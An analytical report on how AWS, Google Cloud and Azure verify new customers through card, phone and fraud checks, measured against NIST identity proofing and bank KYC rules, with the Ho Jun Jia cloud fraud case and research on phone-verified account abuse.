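# Identity, payment and fraud checks when a cloud account is opened

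## What signup asks for and what it would take to know a customer

Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet. Anyone with an email address, a phone and a bank card can usually open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure and have a machine running within minutes. The provider first makes a few checks, mostly on the card and the phone. On *Build in the cloud with an Azure account*, the public page where Azure customers start, Microsoft calls its phone and card checks "identity verification" and says they confirm that account holders "are real people and not bots".

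Microsoft could meet this modest aim and still not know whom it was dealing with. A real person can pay with somebody else's card, open a new account after the provider has closed their earlier ones, or sign up on behalf of a company whose owners take no part in the signup.

Cloud providers sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is computing, storage and networking that customers rent to run software of their own choosing. The provider mostly cannot see what that software does. Most IaaS companies have no access to their customers' workloads, according to the 2023 working draft of *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors*, a report by NSTAC, the committee of industry executives that advises the US president on telecommunications security. Instead, these companies watch for unusual patterns of use and look at billing and payment history. A good deal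 of what a provider knows about a new customer therefore comes from signup.

How much a provider learns about a customer depends on how the customer arrives. A customer opens a self-service account online, without a salesperson or a negotiated contract, by accepting standard terms and providing a card for the provider to charge. A large buyer negotiates price and terms, so someone at the provider has dealt with someone at the customer. Google also offers an intermediate option, an account that pays by monthly invoice. According to an undated trade guide from the publisher Packt, a company has to start with a self-service payments profile and can apply for invoicing once it is a year old and has spent more than $2,500 a month for three months. Google may have changed those figures since. As with any trade credit, Google supplies first and collects later, so it wants a track record that it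 doesn't require from self-service customers.

### The three signups

AWS describes its signup steps most fully in the user guide for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate version of the service for Europe. The applicant gives an email address and an account name, then enters a code that AWS sends to that address. After setting a password, the applicant picks "Business" or "Personal", fills in contact details and accepts the customer agreement. The account now exists, but AWS withholds every service until the applicant has added a valid payment method and passed a phone check. For the phone check, AWS asks for a number where it can reach the applicant within the next few minutes, shows a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated scripts) and delivers a PIN through an automated system. Activation usually follows within minutes but can take a day.

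Signup for the main AWS service follows much the same steps. AWS says in a beginners' tutorial that the process takes five minutes, that the card's address must match the one the bank holds, and that AWS places a small hold on the card for three to five days. According to the tutorial, there is "no difference in account type or functionality" between personal and business accounts, only in the information AWS needs for billing. None of the steps AWS lists for a business account involves looking up the business.

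A newcomer to Google Cloud typically begins with the Free Trial, which provides $300 of credit to spend over 90 days. Google Cloud first requires a credit card or other payment method and, in some countries, a verified bank account as well. It says it uses the payment information to verify the applicant's identity, reduce fraud and create the trial account. The applicant also needs a payments profile, which stores the form of payment, a name, an address and, where the law requires it, a tax number. The profile is either "Individual" or "Business", and Google Cloud warns that the choice is permanent and might matter later for tax and identity verification. It advises people who are not part of an organisation against choosing "Business" because this may create a lot of administrative work for them.

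Google's help page for failed signups describes the checks more fully than the signup instructions do. Google Cloud tells applicants that their name, billing address and contact details must exactly match the card issuer's records, and that they must clear any unpaid balance on an earlier Google account. It also says its systems check "network hygiene and browser signals", and suggests turning off any virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a connection comes from, before trying again.

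Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account* lists four parts of Azure signup: "About you", phone, card and agreement. The applicant needs an account with Microsoft or with GitHub, its code-hosting site. "About you" covers country, name, email address, phone number and card details. Microsoft then sends a code by text message or call, and does not accept internet phone numbers. It refuses prepaid and virtual cards, requires a billing address in the country the applicant chose, and may place a temporary one-dollar hold on the card. Each new customer can get $200 of free credit once, valid for 30 days.

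| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the provider asks for** | Email address, account name, full name and address, phone number, payment method, personal or business | Email address, country, name and address, card or other payment method, individual or business, tax details in some countries | Microsoft or GitHub account, country, name, email address, phone number, credit or debit card |
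| **What it checks** | Control of the email address and the phone; CAPTCHA; card hold; card address against the bank's records | Card hold of $0 to $1; name and billing address against the card issuer's records; unpaid balances; earlier trials or paid use; network and browser signals | Control of the phone; card hold of about $1; billing address against the bank's records; earlier subscriptions |
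| **What it only records** | Account name, company details, the choice of personal or business | Name of the billing account, the choice of individual or business | First and last name, as typed |

The bottom row lists the items for which the companies' signup guides describe no check. Providers may still check some of them, since they have good reason to keep some of their fraud controls secret. For Azure, Microsoft checks the phone number but does not store it as a contact number for the account.

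None of the three normally asks for identity documents at signup, but Google and AWS have additional checks in India. Google must comply with Indian cybersecurity rules, so it gives customers with an Indian billing address 30 days to prove their identity and address or, if the customer is an organisation, to name at least one person with control or influence over its management. AWS likewise lists additional verification for some accounts based in India. Both companies can therefore run document checks on self-service customers when a government requires them, and they choose to use a shorter process elsewhere.

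### Four questions to ask of any check

"Identity verification" is too loose a phrase for judging these steps, since Microsoft applies it to a text message and a bank would apply it to a passport. It helps to split it into four questions:

- Is this a real person and not a bot?
- Is it someone who already has accounts here, perhaps under other names?
- Who is this person or company in law?
- Who controls the account or benefits from it?

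A CAPTCHA tests only whether the applicant is a bot. A phone code also helps detect bots, and it helps a little in spotting repeat customers, because phone numbers cost money and a provider can recognize one it has seen before. Microsoft and Google both try to find returning customers because each allows one free trial per person. Microsoft tells applicants who get an ineligibility message to check that no existing Microsoft account uses the same details. Matching a name and address to a card issuer's records gives only indirect evidence of legal identity, because the bank knew its cardholder but the provider knows only that someone entered that cardholder's details.

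In the standard signups, providers neither ask nor check who controls the account. An employee, a contractor or a hired front can give a true name, a true address and a valid card, and the provider still learns nothing about the person giving them instructions.

A provider can answer one of these questions without answering the others. For example, it could recognise every returning customer by device and card without learning anyone's legal name, or collect a passport from each applicant without noticing that one person had sent in five different ones. A designer therefore has to decide which question a check is meant to answer before judging whether it works.

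### Identity proofing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out a detailed public standard for checking legal identity in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for federal agencies and others who run or rely on identity services. The current revision, released in July 2025, replaced one from 2017. One volume covers identity proofing, which means establishing that a claimed identity exists and that the applicant is its true holder. Cloud providers have no duty to follow the guidelines when they open commercial accounts, but the guidelines are still the best available standard for assessing their checks.

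NIST divides identity proofing into three steps. *Resolution* means collecting enough information to pick out one individual among all the people the service deals with. *Validation* means confirming that the evidence is genuine and that its details match a reliable source, such as the issuing office's records. *Verification* means confirming that the applicant is the person the evidence belongs to. If someone applies with a stolen driving licence, resolution and validation both succeed, because the licence identifies one real person and matches the licensing office's records. Only verification, such as comparing the applicant's face with the photograph, can detect the theft.

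NIST also grades the evidence. Bank accounts and mobile phone accounts are "fair" evidence, because the bank or phone company followed some formal procedure to confirm who the customer was. A physical driving licence is "strong", because it carries a photograph and the issuer works under public oversight. A passport with a chip is "superior", because the issuing state has signed the data cryptographically and a machine can check the signature. The grades help determine which of three identity assurance levels (IALs) is met. Below these levels is a category for no proofing.

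| Level | Evidence required | How the applicant shows that it is theirs | What NIST designed it to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | None | No step required | |
| IAL1 | One piece, of any grade | Returning a code or the value of a tiny payment, logging in to the related account, or a face comparison | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Stricter versions of the same methods, normally for every piece presented | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery and theft of documents |
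| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | On site with a trained agent, who also collects a biometric sample such as a facial image | Also advanced forgery and later denial by the applicant |

At each of NIST's three levels, the organisation must collect a government identifier, such as a passport or Social Security number, and check it against an authoritative or credible source. NIST does not allow organisations to verify applicants at any level by asking them quiz questions about their past.

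A cloud signup collects some of the evidence used for IAL1 but, as the three providers describe it, doesn't check that evidence the way NIST's rules call for. The applicant presents a card that draws on a bank account and a number that belongs to a phone account, and NIST accepts both kinds of account as fair evidence. To use a bank account as evidence, however, the applicant has to log in to it or report the value of a small payment that only the account holder could see. A card hold requires no action from the applicant and only confirms that the card works. The phone code comes closer, since returning a code is one of NIST's approved methods, but NIST also wants the organisation to confirm with the phone company or another credible source whose account it is. None of the three providers describes doing that, and none lists a government identifier among its standard requirements.

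Judging by the published signup steps, an ordinary self-service account falls into NIST's category of no identity proofing. NIST defines this category as having no requirement to link the applicant to a specific real-life person. An organisation may still check some details for other business reasons, and collecting payment is one of them.

Moving up the levels would establish more about a customer's legal identity and would also help identify repeat customers. NIST requires an organisation that lets one person hold several accounts to keep a map of all the accounts that share a government identifier or common core details. Cloud providers that never collect that identifier have to infer the same links from cards, phones and devices.

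Even IAL3 does not establish who controls a company, because NIST's standard covers only natural persons. If a company secretary attended in person with a valid passport and left a biometric sample, the provider would know who the secretary was but still not know who controlled the company.

### What banks mean by knowing a customer

Banks have had to deal with organisations for much longer than cloud providers have, and debates about cloud accounts borrow their vocabulary, often loosely. Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, distinguish the two terms people most often confuse. Know your customer (KYC), the broader term, covers identifying customers and managing the risk they pose for as long as the account lasts. It grew out of the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks watch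 their clients' behaviour for signs of money laundering. A customer identification program (CIP) is the part of KYC that consists of written procedures for collecting and verifying identity when an account is opened. The term dates from the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The mix-up matters in practice because KYC and CIP describe duties of very different size. An executive order of January 2021 told the US Commerce Department to write rules requiring IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers. As Kelly and Saade point out, the order used neither term, NSTAC then discussed it as KYC, and the department's draft rule of 2024 called for a CIP. A provider could satisfy a CIP with one good check on the first day. Under KYC, it would also have to notice when a customer of two years starts to behave like a different customer. Cloud terms leave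 some room for that. Under Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions*, the company may contact customers about how they use the service and expect reasonable documentation in reply, but that right falls well short of a programme for checking customers routinely.

A *beneficial owner* is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the account. Suppose a small software firm opens a cloud account. A holding company owns the firm, and one investor owns the holding company. The firm is the customer, the holding company is the *ultimate parent* because it is at the top of the chain of ownership, and the investor is the beneficial owner. A provider that checked the firm's registration certificate and the passport of the employee who signed up would confirm both legal identities but would not learn the investor's name. Google's process in India comes closer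 by asking an organisation to name someone with influence over its management. However, naming a manager is easier than tracing an owner, and the two may be different people.

### How providers describe their own practice

The signup guides describe what applicants enter. The fullest public accounts of what providers do with that information are the NSTAC draft and the report by Kelly and Saade, and both rest mainly on what providers said about themselves. Microsoft part-funded the Kelly and Saade report, and its working group consisted mostly of people from IaaS companies. The NSTAC subcommittee had two industry co-chairs, Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of the chip and software company Broadcom (NSTAC 2023, May meeting summary). These industry ties are a reason for care with the reports' views on regulation, but they matter less for the descriptions of practice, because companies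 know their own practices and the two reports are largely consistent with each other and with the signup guides.

Both accounts centre on checking some applicants more closely than others. Kelly and Saade write that careful checking conflicts with easy signup, and that mature providers handle this by matching their effort to the risk. An existing customer who adds a product gets little scrutiny because the provider already has a payment history and a record of behaviour. For a new customer, the provider gathers enough data to build a distinctive fingerprint of the user and the device, then checks whether the network address, location, email domain, company information and payment details are consistent with one another. NSTAC reports that some companies turn the result into a score, using models they have trained on past accounts that proved fraudulent or abusive.

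Some companies told NSTAC that they at first collect only limited details to support identity verification, such as a name, address, email address or phone number. They look for inconsistencies, and may refuse to open the account if the mailing address is in one place and the network address or phone number is in another. This makes sense as a fraud control, since someone using a stolen card number often gets the other details wrong. It is weaker as evidence of identity, because the details can be consistent and still all belong to somebody else. It can also flag legitimate customers, such as someone who has just moved abroad and still uses a card from home.

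Providers can respond to a risky signup in several ways besides refusing it. NSTAC uses the word "friction" for anything that slows or limits account creation, and it lists blocks on automated signups, rules that recognise known bad actors, and work with payment processors to stop false identities and payment methods. Some providers cap a new customer's computing power until the customer has built up trust, or vary the limits with the type of payment. Kelly and Saade describe extra checks for applicants who look risky. A provider might ask the applicant to switch off a VPN so that it can see their real location. Some providers ask the applicant to hold a government identity document up to the device's camera. In rare cases, a provider pays an outside company for full identity verification.

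The closest either description of enrolment comes to a number is the word "rare". Neither gives the share of applicants whom providers refuse or the share who ever have to show a document.

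## Checking the payment card

The bank that issues a payment card has usually checked who the cardholder is, because the law requires it to, but the cloud provider sees very little of what the bank found out.

Four parties handle a card payment. The *issuer* is the bank that gave the customer the card. The *merchant* is the seller, here the cloud provider, and the *acquirer* is the merchant's bank. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules on who pays when something goes wrong.

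### What the provider asks and what the bank answers

Before contacting anyone, a merchant can identify a card's issuer from the first six to eight digits of the card number. Lookup tables add the country and whether the card is credit, debit or prepaid. Many thousands of cards share the same prefix, so the merchant can't learn anything about the individual holder from it.

The provider next requests authorisation by sending the card number and expiry date to the issuer and asking it to approve a tiny payment or a payment of zero. The issuer checks the state of the account and the funds available, then approves or declines. AWS usually requests one dollar and cancels the request as soon as the bank approves it, although the dollar may still appear on a statement. Approval means the card account is open, but it is poor evidence that the card can cover a cloud bill of several thousand dollars,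 because the provider requested so little.

The same message can include the security code, the three or four digits printed on the card. The possible replies in *AVS and card verification codes*, a guide for merchants from the US bank Chase, amount to a match, no match, or no check. The code helps against a thief who has only a list of card numbers, but not against one who has seen the card or tricked its owner into typing in all the details.

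Merchants usually compare the billing address with the bank's records through the Address Verification System (AVS), which is looser than the signup guides suggest. Visa advises issuers to rely mainly on the digits in the address, according to *Address Verification System codes and overrides*, a technical page from Increase, a US company that provides card-issuing services. If a cardholder lives at 1 Elm Street with the postcode 91234, a merchant that sends just "1" and "91234" gets a full match. The other possible results are that only the street address matched, only the postcode matched, neither matched, or the issuer could not check.

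When the address is wrong, the merchant decides what to do, since neither Visa nor Increase declines a payment for that reason. The merchant may refuse to save the card, add the result to a risk score or ask for a document. Some issuers do not support address checks, and Chase advises merchants to treat a reply to that effect as "unknown" and look at other signals. A provider with customers all over the world will presumably have to do this quite often.

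These checks all test what the applicant knows. In 3-D Secure, the issuer judges whether its customer is the one using the card. As Visa describes it, the merchant requests authentication before the payment, and the issuer weighs hundreds of data points, such as the device, the location and past spending. If the risk looks low, the issuer authenticates the payment in the background; otherwise it asks for a one-time password or a biometric check such as a fingerprint.

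How often customers get that request depends partly on where they live. European and British rules require banks to check two separate factors for many online payments, with some exemptions. AWS says that customers of its Indian company may have to enter a one-time password, depending on their bank. They must also enter the card's security code, and AWS India charges them two rupees, which it refunds after the check.

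Visa reports fraud of 0.11% on authenticated online transactions and 0.20% on the rest. I would not treat the gap as the effect of 3-D Secure, because merchants often choose which payments to authenticate. The true effect is larger than the gap if they pick the riskiest payments, and smaller if they mostly authenticate where banks are strict anyway. Even if the whole gap were due to 3-D Secure, it would have cut the fraud rate by less than half.

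### What the bank keeps to itself

With some exceptions, the US customer identification rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, as well as a date of birth if the customer is an individual. For a US person, the identification number is a taxpayer number. The bank must also verify the customer's identity.

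The cloud provider normally receives none of this. It gets an approval and some match results, and the match results are the same no matter who typed in the details.

More information about the person making the payment flows the other way, from merchant to bank. Visa has started to pay for it through a programme that launched in the US on April 18, 2026 (Visa, 2026) and reached Canada on October 24. According to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026), merchants in Canada that share a device identifier, network address, email address and billing address get 0.10% off the fee on qualifying consumer credit payments, less a new charge of 0.05%.

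#### Name matching

The AVS codes cover only addresses, so a merchant cannot use them to check that the name matches too, as Google requires. The card networks now offer a separate name check. With Account Name Inquiry, which Visa (2023) describes as an addition to its zero-amount card check, a merchant sends the first, middle and last name and gets a result for each, plus an overall result. *How does Visa calculate account name inquiry (ANI) matches?*, a help page from the payment company Checkout.com, explains that Visa scores how similar the submitted name is to the one on file and often gives the last name extra weight.

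Mastercard has required issuers in the US and Canada to respond to its own name checks since June 3, 2025. Merchants can use both networks' services through a payment processor such as Adyen. According to Adyen's guide *Name validation*, the check works only for zero-value requests on Visa and Mastercard cards in the US, the UK and Europe, and only if the issuer supports it. Adyen's *Verify cardholder names with Name Validation* (2025), which announced the feature, said there had previously been no way to confirm a name directly with the issuer. That seems to conflict with Visa's description from 2023, though the feature may well have been new to Adyen's customers. The signup guides from AWS, Google and Microsoft do not mention any of these services.

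There is some evidence that a name match predicts less fraud. Visa's *Current builds higher member trust by providing more seamless experiences* (2025) describes a three-month pilot at Current, a US financial app whose customers add a debit card to fund their accounts. In the pilot, 0.0322% of deposits from cards with a full name match led to chargebacks, compared with 0.0743% from cards with no match. The case study is marketing material and the comparison is not an experiment, but a more than twofold difference is useful to a fraud team.

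A name mismatch is a much weaker reason to turn somebody away. Out of 100,000 deposits from cards with no name match, about 74 ended in a chargeback. Those cards had already passed Current's other checks, so a cloud provider might see a higher rate among unscreened applicants. Even so, refusing every mismatch would probably turn away many more honest people than thieves, including some who have changed their name or are using a partner's card.

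Adyen advertises name validation as a help with KYC requirements. It can help a little, because applicants have to give a name that matches the bank's file. But a thief with full card details will usually have the name too, and Visa does not screen the names against sanctions or money-laundering lists. The name services currently return only how well the name matches. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Debuts New Tool for Verifying Cardholders’ ID* describes a service that goes further, letting a merchant confirm an attribute such as age with the card issuer. A cloud provider could in principle use something similar to ask a bank about a customer's legal identity.

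### Who pays when the card is stolen

A chargeback usually starts when a cardholder sees a payment they do not recognise and complains to their bank, the issuer. According to Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024), the issuer sends the transaction back to the merchant's bank, the acquirer, which takes the money out of the merchant's account if the dispute is valid. The merchant can sometimes contest this with evidence. If the merchant fails, Visa says, "it is the merchant's loss". The acquirer has to cover the amount if the merchant's account is empty, so it also has reason to care how carefully its merchants check payment cards.

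Passing the ordinary card checks does little to protect a cloud provider. Visa lets a merchant contest a dispute based on a full address match, but only if the billing and shipping addresses are the same and the merchant has signed proof of delivery. A cloud provider can't meet these conditions because it ships nothing. A merchant can also contest a dispute if the issuer doesn't support address or security-code checks, or if the issuer approved a payment despite a wrong code. The provider therefore bears the loss in the most important case, when a thief has copied the card details and the bank correctly confirms them.

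Under Visa's rules, 3-D Secure generally protects a merchant from fraud disputes when the card issuer authenticates the cardholder, or when the merchant tries to use 3-D Secure but the issuer or cardholder does not take part. There are exceptions, and the rules vary by region. A cloud provider can therefore be protected from a loss on a payment even when nobody has confirmed anything about the customer. Because the provider bills for computing after the customer has used it, it cannot assume that authentication at signup will protect it when somebody disputes a bill a month later.

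| Check | What the provider learns | What a good result suggests | Protection from a fraud chargeback under Visa's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Card-number prefix** | Issuer, country and card type | What kind of card it is | None |
| **Authorisation** | Approved or declined | The account is open | None by itself |
| **Security code** | Match, no match or not checked | The applicant has the full card details | None from a match |
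| **Address match** | Full, partial or no match, or not checked | The applicant knows the cardholder's house number and postcode | Only with signed proof of delivery |
| **Name match** | Full, partial or no match, or not checked | The applicant knows the cardholder's name | None, according to TabaPay's *Account Name Inquiry FAQ*, from a payment processor |
| **3-D Secure** | Authenticated, attempted or not authenticated | If authenticated, the issuer believes its customer is present | Usually, even if only attempted |

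A chargeback does not always mean a card was stolen. Some cardholders dispute payments they made themselves, as a cloud customer might after an unexpectedly large bill. Visa has a separate evidence programme to help merchants contest these claims. A provider that treats every chargeback as a stolen identity will mislabel some of its customers.

#### The networks' limits on fraud

Card networks also limit how many fraudulent or disputed payments a merchant can have. For payments made without the physical card, Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio of fraud reports plus disputes to settled transactions. On April 1, 2026, it cut the limit for merchants from 2.2% to 1.5% in the US, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific. In those regions, the limit applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. A provider with 100,000 card payments a month would reach both thresholds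 at 1,500 reports and disputes, while one with a million payments would not reach the 1.5% limit until it had 15,000.

The charge for exceeding the limit is modest. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, another Checkout.com help page, puts it at $8 per dispute or fraud report, or $12,000 a month for a merchant with 1,500 of them. Pressure from the acquirer may matter more. Visa flags an acquirer once the ratio across all its merchants reaches 0.5%, and calls it excessive at 0.7%, so a merchant at 1.4% is within its own limit but still pushes its acquirer's ratio towards those thresholds.

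Visa has a further limit for card testing, where criminals try large numbers of card details to find ones that work. A merchant reaches the limit when it has at least 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up at least 20% of its authorisation requests. A signup form that checks cards for free is an obvious target, so cloud providers have a reason to block automated signups even when no account is opened.

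These limits give providers a strong but fairly narrow reason to keep fraud down. Visa counts transactions regardless of size, so a huge bill charged to a stolen card raises the ratio no more than a subscription for a few dollars. A customer who hides their identity but pays every bill does not raise the ratio.

### Prepaid and virtual cards

Microsoft's published rules ban prepaid and virtual cards. A virtual card is a card number that exists only electronically, often for a single purpose. Google Cloud warns that it may not accept prepaid cards, virtual cards and "certain unverified business cards". AWS's instructions for opening and activating an account do not mention prepaid cards. None of the three providers explains its policy.

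One reason is that a cloud provider bills after use, and a prepaid card may not hold enough to cover the bill. Customers who can buy cheap prepaid cards can also use a new number each time to get another free trial. Fraud protection is weaker too, as TabaPay lists non-reloadable prepaid cards as an exception to Visa's protection when the merchant has only attempted 3-D Secure.

The other reason is that US banks do not have to identify the holder of every prepaid card. Under guidance announced by the OCC (2016), which regulates national banks, a general-purpose prepaid card counts as an account if it is reloadable or gives access to credit or an overdraft. The bank must then identify the cardholder. If the card has none of these features, the bank's customer is the company that manages the card programme, according to a legal note on JD Supra, so the bank does not have to identify the cardholder.

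Refusing non-reloadable cards therefore excludes cards that may have no identified holder. This reason does not justify banning all prepaid cards, because a ban would also cover reloadable cards whose holders a US bank has had to identify. The identity argument is even weaker for virtual cards, since many belong to an ordinary bank or credit account. A provider might still refuse them because returning customers are harder to spot when their card numbers keep changing.

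Refusing prepaid and virtual cards also shuts out honest customers, including people who cannot get a credit card or an ordinary bank account. Others use a prepaid card to cap their spending, which is sensible for a beginner on a service that bills by use. Some companies give staff virtual cards so that each project has its own budget, and some people use them to keep their real card number from merchants. The providers do not state on their signup pages how many applicants they refuse for this reason. A designer who wants a narrower rule could accept a prepaid card with a low spending limit, or offer these customers another way to prove who they are.

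### The case of Ho Jun Jia

In October 2019, US prosecutors in Seattle unsealed a 14-count indictment alleging that Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, used stolen identities and card details to open cloud accounts and mine cryptocurrency between October 2017 and February 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* puts the unpaid computing at more than $5 million. Ho was briefly one of AWS's largest consumers of data by volume.

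The main victim was Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video-game company Riot Games. According to The Star (2022), Ho used Merrill's details to get about $5.2 million of services from AWS and about $250,000 from Google. AWS kept supplying Ho after a $1.8 million bill went unpaid. Ho also opened an AWS account in another man's name, but got only $21 of computing from it.

Merrill's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024), AWS suspended the account in January 2018 after repeatedly emailing "Merrill" about payment without success. Police arrested Ho in Singapore in September 2019. He pleaded guilty there to 12 charges, including cheating, unauthorised access to computer material and a drug offence, and on June 23, 2022, a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The US charges were allegations when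 prosecutors announced them.

Ho mined about 1,470 units of the cryptocurrency Ether and sold 203 of them for around S$350,000, which he spent on gambling and personal expenses. He paid nothing back to his victims. Merrill lost no money because the cloud companies refunded the payments. The companies bore the loss, although supplying the computing probably cost them less than the $5.4 million they would normally charge for it.

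The public accounts do not list the card checks that AWS and Google made. But Merrill was a real person with a real card, so his name and address could have matched the issuer's records. The card networks' fraud limits would also have done little to stop Ho. He made about 40 purchases from AWS with Merrill's card, a tiny number for a company of that size, and it was an American Express card, which Visa does not monitor. AWS cut Ho off because he stopped paying, and if he had kept paying, nothing about the card would have led AWS to check the account again.

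### Which questions a valid card answers

A valid card is weak evidence that the applicant is a real person, since a bot can submit card details. It is more useful for finding people who already have accounts, because the provider can compare it with the cards on earlier accounts. This comparison will miss someone who uses a different card each time and may wrongly link relatives or colleagues who share one.

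The card gives the provider a lead on the account holder's legal identity. The issuer usually knows who its customer is, and investigators with the right legal powers can ask for that information. In Ho's case the card led to Merrill, and Singapore police instead found Ho by tracing a user ID to his social media accounts.

A valid card does not settle who controls the cloud account, even when the cardholder is genuine and has agreed to pay.

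## Checking the phone number

AWS and Microsoft check a phone number as well as a card at signup. Google sometimes requires a phone check before a person can create a Google account, which Google Cloud customers use to sign in. Google's *Verify your account* says the check is meant to confirm that "you're a real person".

### What a one-time code proves

A correct one-time code shows that someone who can receive calls or messages at the number is taking part in the signup at that moment.

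The code does not reveal that person's name. It does not reveal their location either, because a phone number keeps its country code when its owner travels. The number may also belong to someone other than the applicant. Google advises people whose number it rejects to try a friend's or relative's, and Microsoft accepts any number that meets its technical requirements. This is reasonable help for an honest person with a faulty phone, but it means that neither company can treat the number as good evidence of who the applicant is.

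Some websites offer shared phone numbers and publish every message they receive, so any visitor can read a code sent to one. In *Your Code is 0000*, Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023) followed 17,141 of these numbers on 29 sites for almost a year and collected about 71 million messages. Nearly 80% of the messages contained a one-time password or a single-use link, and the senders included Amazon, Facebook and banks. When the researchers searched for such sites again 18 months later, half of the original ones no longer appeared in the results and 18 new ones did, so a provider that wants to block these numbers has to keep updating its list.

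Thousands of Britons use temporary phone numbers to protect their privacy while shopping online or dating, according to *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026). A temporary number is therefore a reason to check an applicant more closely, but not enough to assume fraud.

### Looking up the number and limiting its reuse

Before sending a code, a provider can look up which phone company runs the number and whether it is a mobile line, a landline or an internet-telephony (VoIP) number, which works without a SIM card. Some commercial services also return a risk rating. DMA's *Mobile phone Verification* (2014) describes one from Telesign, which then listed Google and Microsoft as customers.

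VoIP numbers matter because a business can buy thousands of them cheaply. They often carry data that identifies the company behind them, and many platforms now block them. A number from an ordinary SIM card is much harder to tell apart from a normal customer's.

A provider can also limit how many accounts one number may open, using only its own record of the numbers it has already seen. Without either control, a code proves very little. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites in Europe, covers 15 age-check operators, one of which accepted a phone number as proof of age. That operator failed to notice that the number was virtual, and accepted it again a few minutes later.

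The three cloud providers differ in how much they disclose about these controls:

- Microsoft, which bars VoIP numbers and does not keep the number as a contact, does not specify whether it keeps a record for spotting reuse.
- Google limits both the accounts a number can create and the times it can serve for verification, without publishing either limit. It allows a home phone if the applicant chooses a call.
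- AWS sends its code by text or call, and warns that a number already on another AWS account may fail. It recommends a separate number for each account, which is awkward for a company that runs dozens of accounts for good reasons.

### Honest applicants who get stuck

Phone checks can fail for mundane reasons. Azure applicants need a phone that can receive calls or texts from a US number, but some phone companies block international calls. In the Azure China edition of its signup guide, Microsoft adds that people whose country is missing from the list of country codes cannot sign up. Google warns that messages may be delayed in densely populated areas.

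In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure signup process for free account*, Patel (2025) described getting an error immediately after requesting a code and said others had been reporting it for about a month. A Microsoft moderator replied with the phone requirements and directed Patel to customer support.

As a fallback, AWS support staff can activate an account manually, and applicants can ask for this before their account is active. This does not always work. One commenter on AWS's help page had been trying for more than a month and had five support cases open, and each got the same automated reply asking them to verify their phone number.

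These are individual complaints, and AWS, Google and Microsoft do not publish failure rates on their help pages. Still, the complaints show why the route for people who fail the phone check must not require them to pass it.

### Measuring the check in money

A determined person can always get another phone number, so the check works by making each new account more expensive. Its strength can be measured by that added cost.

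Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues did this for Google accounts in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014). The researchers, most of them at Google, tracked prices at 14 sellers of phone-verified accounts. They bought 2,217 accounts from seven of the sellers and another 2,478 later. Google also supplied a sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts that it had disabled for abuse.

Phone-verified accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand, 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without phone verification. CAPTCHAs added almost nothing to the price because human solvers charged 70 cents per thousand. All the accounts in the first batch worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

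In the sample of disabled accounts, fewer than 30% of the phone numbers were unique. Abusers typically had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. A second code sent a few weeks after signup would presumably have caught many abusers, but also some honest people who had changed their number.

During the study, the price of Google accounts fell by 30–40% while abusers were making heavy use of free VoIP numbers. Google then blocked some of these numbers and limited other known VoIP numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, to one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level. In their 2014 paper, the researchers call the link between cheap numbers and cheap accounts a correlation, but the recovery after Google acted makes a causal explanation quite plausible.

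The study also indicates how many honest users a ban on VoIP would turn away. At the most heavily abused VoIP company, 41% of registrations were good, so a total ban would have turned away about two honest people for every three abusers. At the next seven phone companies on the list, between 91% and 99% were good. Blocking any of those would have turned away far more honest people than abusers, so a limit on reuse was a better fit.

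#### Why reuse limits matter so much

If one number can open several accounts, the abuser spreads its cost over all of them. Suppose a number costs *K*, can open *m* accounts, and each account has other costs *c*, such as an email address. Then the cost per account, when the abuser uses every number fully, is:

*K*/*m* + *c*

In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) applied this to the 2014 prices. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents, and they assumed it could open five accounts. Other costs came to about half a cent per account. Sharing SIM cards therefore cut the cost per account to between 3 and 9 cents, compared with nearly 15 cents for an account with its own number. A provider that assumed one number per account would have overestimated the abuser's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The cheapest accounts on the market sold for 8.5 cents, which is hard to explain unless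 sellers were sharing numbers or had found a cheaper source.

On the same figures, a limit of three accounts per number would have removed the saving when SIM cards cost 42 cents, and a limit of one would have been necessary at 14 cents. Such a limit does not affect a customer who wants only one account, but it does inconvenience families and small firms that share a phone. Maleki and colleagues also tried newer verification prices and got a limit of one account per number for the US and one to four for the UK, but they had to combine those prices with SIM prices from 2014, so these results are only illustrative.

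### What a verification costs now

The newer prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what sellers charge to receive a verification code on a buyer's behalf. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, announced the index alongside a paper in *Science*. Researchers identified 17 sellers, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and used four at a time to calculate prices. The index covers more than 500 platforms and, according to COTSI's *Methodology*, weights average prices by the number of verifications on offer.

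The figures below are averages from the year to July 2025.

| Country of the number | Price | Platform, worldwide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
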